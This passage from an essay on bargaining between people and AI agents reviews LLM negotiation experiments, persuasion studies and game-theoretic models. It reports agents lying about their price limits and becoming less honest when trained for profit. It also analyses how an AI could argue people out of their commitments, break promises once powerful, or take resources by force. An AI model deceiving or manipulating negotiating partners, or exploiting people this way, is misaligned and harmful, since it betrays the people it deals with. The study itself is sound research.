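These percentages measure a group's total gain, so they don't show one player extracting money from another. Every group contained only one kind of player, so no person faced a Bayesian agent. The agent's forecasts assume that others will accept any profitable swap, which was true of other Bayesian agents because they ran the same program. It would probably have asked for too much from people who turn down lopsided offers. The agent both forecasts and calculates, so its success can't be credited to either alone. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and later experiments use their successors.

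Calculation errors are easier to isolate. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A supplier and a buyer bargained over a quantity of goods and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The instructions included the formulas for each side's profit, so an agent could check whether a contract would lose it money. The weakest of the nine models still accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the strongest.

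The extraction result assumes that nobody accepts less than her reservation value. An agent that can't work out its own reservation value may accept less, and the other side can profit from such mistakes without predicting anything. In an experiment that Liang and Xu describe, Chen and Huang had people bargain as retailers with a language model as the supplier. The results resembled bargaining between people in many ways, but the model needed guidance about its minimum profit to behave consistently.

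### When one side knows the other's limit

In *Used Car Salesbots*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) gave one agent the other's reservation value, which is what the predictor in the extraction result most wants to know. Two copies of the same model haggled over groceries such as rice or tinned tuna for up to six rounds, each sending a message and a price in every round. They traded at the midpoint of the two prices as soon as the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. In some trials both agents knew both reservation values, and in others one or both knew only the range in which the other's lay.

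The same model played both sides, so a difference in calculating ability could not explain who won. The table shows how the surplus was divided, counting a failed deal as zero.

| Model | Buyer's share when both knew both limits | Buyer's share when only the seller knew both | Seller's share when only the buyer knew both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 64% |
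| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 64% |

The side that didn't know the other's limit got more than half every time, the reverse of what standard bargaining theory predicts. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed agent's opening price worked as an anchor, towards which the informed agent conceded, but they did not test this explanation separately. Schelling's argument doesn't explain the result, because the uninformed agents had not committed themselves to any position and the informed agents were free to stand firm.

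Informed agents also tried to mislead. Another model, GPT-5.2, read each conversation and scored honesty on a scale where 0 meant outright lies, 2 meant withholding information without lying, and 4 meant being helpful even against one's own interest. The informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. One seller whose minimum was $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price. In a trial where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum about $1 above its real one.

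The uninformed agents were slightly too trusting, scoring 2.25 to 2.69 on a similar scale where 2 means weighing claims critically. When neither side knew the other's limit, the OpenAI and Anthropic models were more sceptical, scoring 1.4 to 1.9. GPT-5.2 was both a bargainer and the judge, so its scores for its own conduct call for some caution. The prices, which don't depend on the judge, show that bluffing did not win the informed agents the larger share.

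The experiment measured prices and honesty, but not how well an uninformed agent could guess the other's limit. It also gave the informed agent the other's valuation rather than a forecast of the other's behaviour.

The models could learn to use the information, however. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, as a buyer who knew the seller's limit, and rewarded it for its own profit. Against an untrained seller who didn't know the buyer's limit, its share of the surplus rose by 34 to 37 percentage points, depending on the training method. When the buyer didn't know the seller's limit, the same training raised its share by only 10 to 14 points. The gap suggests that the trained buyer was using what it knew, but it may also reflect that the buyer had practised only in the informed case.

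Training also made the agents less honest, by 0.35 points for buyers and up to 0.72 for sellers. Under one method, the trained seller's average price was above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on the average deal. When the researchers trained one model to play both sides, it closed fewer deals and the total gain fell by up to 14% of the surplus.

In the example that Miceli-Barone and colleagues reproduce from this last case, the trained model's messages were almost the same bland pleasantries as before, but in its offers it now pushed for prices beyond the other side's limit.

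### Holding out

In a larger tournament, the models that conceded slowly did best. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, each of which played both buyer and seller against every model. Neither side knew the other's limit or whether a profitable deal existed. The most successful model opened far from its own limit, conceded gradually, and got both the largest share of the surplus and the highest rate of agreement. A model that conceded quickly did worst as a buyer on both measures.

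A seller who can't predict what each buyer would pay can partly make up for it by lowering his price slowly. The earlier seller, with six buyers who would pay 100 and four who would pay 50, could ask each of them for 100 first and come down to 50 only after a refusal. If buyers accept the first price they are willing to pay, he earns as much as he would if he knew each buyer's value. But the method fails against buyers patient enough to wait for the lower price.

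Bergemann and colleagues cite similar evidence about people. Backus and colleagues studied more than 25 million negotiations on eBay and found that more patient buyers paid less and experienced bargainers gained more. Green and Plunkett trained programs on eBay's records. The programs did better than people by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer.

A model that opens high and waits may also calculate better than its rivals, and the tournament can't separate the effects of the two. Liang and Xu could, because they changed an agent's patience without changing the model. They told each agent how much value a deal would lose, for itself and for the other side, with each round of delay. Among the factors they varied within the experiment, these rates of loss accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the surplus was divided. The model's capability, the strength of demand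 and who made the first offer accounted for the other 10%.

An agent that loses little by waiting has a good reason not to give in, so this measures something slightly different from obstinacy. But a company can choose the number it gives its agent, and can tell the agent to bargain as if it lost nothing by waiting, even when the company loses a great deal. The agent then resembles Schelling's negotiator who lacks the authority to concede. This works only if the other side knows about the instruction, as it did in this experiment.

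Liang and Xu found that more patience was not always better and that the best setting depended on the model and its role. The agents already took 2.98 rounds on average to agree, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. When the rules penalized delay, it used up 21 to 34% of the possible gain.

### When agents bargain for people

Companies have begun to delegate this kind of bargaining to AI agents. Walmart, for instance, uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate smaller contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to Liang and Xu. Someone who uses an agent may face an opponent whose agent is better.

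Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the company ran in December 2025 with 69 of its employees. Anthropic's Claude models interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then bargained for them without consulting them again. Each employee had $100 to spend. The Claude agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees actually exchanged the goods.

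Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, though only one run counted. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Those differences are about 13% and 12% of the average price, $20.05. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

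Swapping one model for another changes its forecasts, its calculations and its willingness to hold out all at once, so the experiment can't show which of them accounts for the $2.68. One example suggests that the opening price and competition among buyers mattered. Opus asked $60 for a laboratory-grown ruby, and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby, and a buyer talked it down to $35.

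Telling an agent to be tough made little difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. Aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less. Patience mattered a great deal in Liang and Xu's experiment, where each side knew how patient the other was. An Anthropic employee's instruction to lowball was private, so it could affect the other side only through her agent's offers. That may partly explain why toughness mattered less than patience, though the two experiments differ in many other ways.

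A more capable model isn't always a better bargainer. When Liang and Xu replaced a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini against the same GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's share fell only from 37.9% to 35.2%. Across companies, capability was a poor predictor of who won. Google's best model captured 67% of the surplus as a buyer against rivals' best models and 48% as a seller, while Alibaba's best model, also highly capable, kept only 27% as a seller. These differences may not last, since companies replace their models every few months. Anthropic had moved from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7 by the time of the grocery experiment, and had replaced Opus 4.7 by September 2026.

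The employees whom Haiku represented didn't seem to notice that they had done worse. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Anthropic also asked participants to rank what their agents had bought and sold in each of the four runs, without telling them which model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku one. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

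The participants' rankings reflected more than price, because they also ended up with different things in different runs. Still, they could compare the results side by side. In an ordinary market, a customer whose agent overpays by $2.45 never sees what a better agent would have paid, so she has no particular reason to replace it or tell it to hold out for a lower price.

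## What would decide a bargain between a person and a superhuman AI?

A customer who knows she could get more still has to hold out for it. Suppose she is dividing $100 with an AI that predicts people far better than they predict it and tries to maximize its average earnings. She demands m dollars. The AI can agree or offer her $1 in the hope that she gives in. Nobody has observed such a bargain. Researchers have measured some parts of it, such as how well AI systems persuade people, but claims about the rest rely on argument.

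### How firm is she?

Let q be the probability, as the AI judges it, that she would give in to $1. That offer earns the AI 99q on average, while meeting her demand earns it 100 − m. It therefore prefers to meet the demand when

m < 100 − 99q

| Chance that she gives in to $1 | Highest demand the AI will meet | What the AI keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $90 | $10 |
| 0.3 | $70 | $30 |
| 0.5 | $50 | $50 |

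The commitment result therefore still holds when there is some chance that the person will give in. A person with a 10% chance of giving in can still get $90, and each further percentage point costs her 99 cents. If she is more likely than not to give in, the AI keeps more than half of the money.

She also has to refuse offers better than $1. If she demands $90, the AI gets $10 by agreeing, so it would rather offer her $50 unless the chance that she accepts is below 20%. It would also rather offer her $80 unless the chance that she accepts that is below 50%. A demand of $50 can work even if the AI is less sure that she will refuse a lower offer, since it gains from offering $20 only if the chance that she accepts is above 62.5%, the limit in Yudkowsky's rule. Someone who isn't sure she would refuse lower offers therefore does better to ask for less.

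The calculation assumes that the AI cannot tell whether she will give in. Suppose 30 in 100 of the people who demand $70 would give in. An AI that can't tell who they are pays everyone $70 and keeps $30. An exact predictor offers those 30 people $1 each and pays the others $70, so it keeps $50.70 on average. Its whole gain comes from the people who would have given in. The others still get their $70, and could have demanded $99.

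It also assumes that a refusal ends the deal. If the AI can come back and meet the demand later, it loses nothing by offering $1 first and repeating the offer. A person with a one in ten chance of giving in each time is more likely than not to give in by the seventh attempt. She can prevent this by walking away for good after one low offer, but she has to be firm about that too.

People in laboratory experiments often refuse offers of less than 20% of the sum, so many would probably turn down $1 out of $100. They may be much more likely to give in when the sum is large, because refusing 1% of $10 million means giving up $100,000.

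### Can the AI talk her out of it?

The AI can also try to raise q by arguing the person out of her commitment, which Schelling called casuistry. It can try to show her that she isn't really committed, or that she has miscalculated what her commitment requires. It can also try to make the commitment so unclear that the people she answers to can't tell whether she has kept it. For example, a union's vow to link wages to productivity is weaker if "productivity" turns out to have several meanings.

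Suppose a person has resolved to take half the profit from a project that brings in $100. If the AI persuades her that $40 of costs should be deducted first, her share falls from $50 to $30, even though she has kept to her principle.

A bargainer who is ready to concede something needs an excuse, because conceding can make her earlier commitment look like a fraud. Schelling advised the other side to supply the excuse by showing that the concession fits what she said before. The other side then can't treat the concession as a sign that she will concede again. An AI that could predict which excuse a particular person would accept should be good at this, but nobody has tested it.

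The best evidence on persuasion in general comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In three of its experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader without being told whether the persuader was human, and rated it again. AI models moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions. After about eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind.

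In a fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity.

None of this measures q. The persuaders were not asking for anything for themselves, but a bargainer knows that the other side profits when she gives in, so she may discount its arguments. The researchers also acknowledge that experienced negotiators might be more persuasive than the people they tested. On the other hand, they told the models to supply information, which is a general strategy, and an AI that predicted its listener well might do better by tailoring its arguments to each person.

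The experiments also suggest that a person could partly defend herself by accepting only short messages and taking her time, which would expose her to fewer of the AI's arguments. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, though it was still as persuasive as they were.

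Delay might also help the person. AI had moved opinions by 12.9 points immediately after the conversation, but only 1.9 points of that shift remained five to ten months later. Once a person has signed a contract, this fading helps her only if she can still cancel. The researchers did not measure the effect in between, so it is unknown how much a week's delay would help.

### Who can bind whom?

A person who doubts she can hold firm can arrange things so that she is unable to give in. Schelling mentioned time locks on bank vaults, and a Yale rule that stopped instructors from changing a grade once they had recorded it, so students gained nothing by pleading with them. Laws can protect bargainers in the same way. If the law forbids anyone to work for less than a certain wage, an employer gains nothing by predicting which workers would accept less, or by persuading them to. The drawbacks are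 that jobs worth less than the minimum disappear and that one figure has to suit a great many people.

Private contracts look weaker against an AI. The house buyer could protect her bet by making it with too many people for the seller to track down, but an AI that can run thousands of copies of itself could write to all of them in an afternoon. A law looks harder to undo, because there is no partner to buy off and changing it takes time and usually happens in public.

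A board or committee can make a person's side firmer or weaker, depending on its voting rule. Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of winning over each of nine members, independently. Its chance of winning a majority is about 10%, so it will accept a demand of $90, instead of the $70 it would accept from a single member. But if its chance with each member is 60%, it wins a majority about 73% of the time, and the board is easier to win over than any one member. Requiring all nine to agree to a concession would cut the AI's chance to 1%. The assumption of independence is doubtful, because an argument that wins over one member may well win over the rest.

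She could also send an agent, possibly software, with fixed instructions. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), a study of persuasion between automated agents, reports that fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a task, is linked to a loss of refusal. A customised agent may therefore say yes more often than its owner realises. The other side also has to believe that the agent will hold firm. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) makes the same point about surrogate goals, which protect an agent only if whoever threatens it believes it has them.

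An AI that bargains with millions of people can stake its reputation on any one deal, which few of them can do. Schelling observed that a union with many negotiations under way has this advantage over a firm that deals only with that union. Suppose an AI has $100 to split with each of a million customers. It offers each of them $40, and one demands $70. Agreeing would earn the AI $30, and refusing would earn it nothing. But if one customer in a thousand heard of the concession and got the same terms, the AI would lose $30 on each of about 1,000 other deals, so it does better to refuse.

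Schelling noted that bargainers can stake their reputation on a deal only if both the first offer and the final terms are public. An AI that secretly gives every customer a different price can hardly claim that a concession to one would oblige it to concede to all. Customers can also remove the advantage of reputation by bargaining together, since the AI then has no other deals to protect and risks losing every deal at once.

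Software can commit itself more easily than people can. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), imagines AIs that commit to programs that respond to each other. One such program demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually accept, and otherwise insists on at least half. Against people, it would take everything from those who would give in and leave half to those who demanded half and were certain to hold out.

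But the model concerns two AIs whose commitments are credible to each other. A person usually can't inspect an AI's program, and a commitment she can't see gives her no reason to yield. To make credible commitments to people, an AI might need the devices that people use, such as published prices, contracts and laws.

The order of moves may matter more than the tools. A company can fix its AI's policy before the AI meets any customers, and it has a reason to. According to *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, a bargainer who waits to learn the other side's demand loses the chance to influence it. This is the commitment race again, and a customer who decides at the checkout to be firm has already lost it. Unions and legislatures can still win it if the company knows their positions when it writes the policy.

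The side that chooses whom to deal with can avoid people who hold firm. If an AI has one job to fill, worth $100 to it, and somebody else would do it for $40, a woman who wants the job can demand at most $39, because the AI could keep $60 by hiring the other person. When the AI is selling her software that it can copy freely, it loses a sale if she refuses, even if other people buy. The same person may therefore have more leverage when she buys from an AI than when she works for one.

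### Can people predict the AI?

In one respect, today's models are easier to predict than people, because a tester can put the same offer to the same model hundreds of times. Someone with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run private copies of it before a negotiation. Records of its past deals would also help predict it.

Several things stop people from relying on this. Many companies keep their weights secret, and they can replace a model or change its instructions overnight. A model might also behave differently when it detects a test, though Kovařík and colleagues assume this doesn't happen.

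Reliable prediction alone would not win a person the surplus. If she foresees that the AI will never offer more than $1 and makes her best response, she takes the dollar, which makes the AI the leader. Prediction helps her more when the problem is trust. Alice, for example, could let a program manage her savings once she could test whether it would cheat.

Trust matters most when the AI delivers its side of the bargain later. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay from If Anyone Builds It by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers an AI that people could still shut down. It offers them a generous share of the future if they let it grow into a superintelligence. The essay argues that such an AI probably wouldn't value keeping promises for its own sake, and that nobody could punish it for breaking them once it was powerful. A weaker AI might promise sincerely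 and still fail to bind the smarter system it became, much as adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four.

The problem can be compared to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. She should buy only if the chance that it works is above 80%. But salesmen who can see that she knows nothing about cars will bring out the broken ones, so she can't rely on her estimate of the average salesman. Only learning to tell good cars from bad would help her.

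The same researchers have shown that programs can solve this problem between themselves. Their FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and two FairBots always cooperate, even when their code differs. A person can't prove that a large AI model will cooperate. The researchers conclude that two superintelligences could make binding deals with each other but not with people.

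In reply to a similar argument by Nate Soares, Noosphere89, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argued that people could still get good outcomes from an AI that doesn't share their values. Noosphere89 assumes that people will find ways to make an AI reveal what it knows, or will need to do so only in limited cases. Noosphere89 puts the chance that the first human-level AI rapidly improves itself beyond human understanding at 2 to 3%. If progress is gradual, people can check an AI's conduct while they are still able to punish it, so the AI has a practical reason to behave well.

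Both sides of this debate are arguing about systems that nobody has been able to test. The existing measurements are of conversation, and they favour the pessimists. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners thought it had lied or made things up. People probably can't find out whether an AI will keep its word by talking to it.

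People also may not know what an AI would lose if bargaining failed. The philosopher Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that bargaining between people and AIs is especially likely to break down because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the systems are hard to interpret. Suppose a person and an AI are dividing $100, and she doesn't know whether the AI could get $60 from somebody else or would get nothing without her. It would accept a demand of up to $39 if it had the other offer and up to $99 if it didn't. If she thinks the probability of another offer is above about 61%, she should ask for $39, though she will get $60 less than she could have if there isn't one.

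### What happens without a deal?

Competition between AIs helps a person even if she is not firm at all. If a second AI offers her $50, she needs no resolve to turn down $1 from the first, and it is harder to argue her into taking the $1 because she can see that $50 is more. Rivals that predict her perfectly may still have to give her almost everything, as in the earlier case of two proposers bidding for one responder.

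Rival AIs help the person only if they actually compete. Two copies of a model working for the same owner have no reason to outbid each other. AIs from different companies might learn to keep their offers low, especially if they can predict each other. Switching also has to be easy, because a customer who would lose ten years of records by leaving gains less from a rival's offer than its advertised price suggests.

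Everything so far assumes that the AI gets nothing from her unless she agrees. If it can take what it wants, it doesn't need to predict her threshold or meet her demand. The economist Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks when an AI with no concern for people would still trade with them. In the paper, the AI wants zinc that people own and can either buy it or steal it. People then decide whether to punish theft.

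Suppose the AI gains 10 if it steals the zinc and goes unpunished, gains 6 if it trades, and loses 5 if it steals and is punished. People lose 8 if the zinc is stolen. If they would lose only 3 by recovering it and punishing the AI, they will do so, and the AI foresees this and trades. If they would lose 12, they won't, and the AI steals. People's resolve matters here as it did in the $100 game, since the AI would also trade if it believed they had a firm policy of punishing theft no matter how much they lost by doing so.

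Thompson then removes the possibility of punishment and finds three other restraints. If people can move to the territory of a rival AI, one that takes too much loses its future income. If they can't leave, an AI that expects to stay in control still has an interest in what they produce. Suppose they would produce 100 units a year if it took 60, and nothing after the first year if it took everything. The AI does better by taking 60 every year if it values a unit next year at more than 0.4 of a unit now. And if the AI has no long-term stake in them, people can refuse to produce more than they need to survive. The AI can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so it has to pay for them in advance.

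On this account, the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and it cares little about the future. Historians and economists have studied how punishment, exit and concern for the future restrain human rulers and bandits in dealing with their victims, so the argument has more support than a model alone would give it. People also do badly in several of the other cases. For example, an AI that takes 60% of everything forever, without asking for consent, comes close to the extraction result.

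The MIRI researchers would dispute the premise. They expect that a superintelligence could almost certainly serve its goals better with something other than free and flourishing people, so it would have no reason to leave resources with them. The disagreement is over whether people would still produce anything the AI couldn't get with fewer resources on its own. If machines can mine zinc using fewer resources than people need, people gain no bargaining power by threatening to stop mining it.
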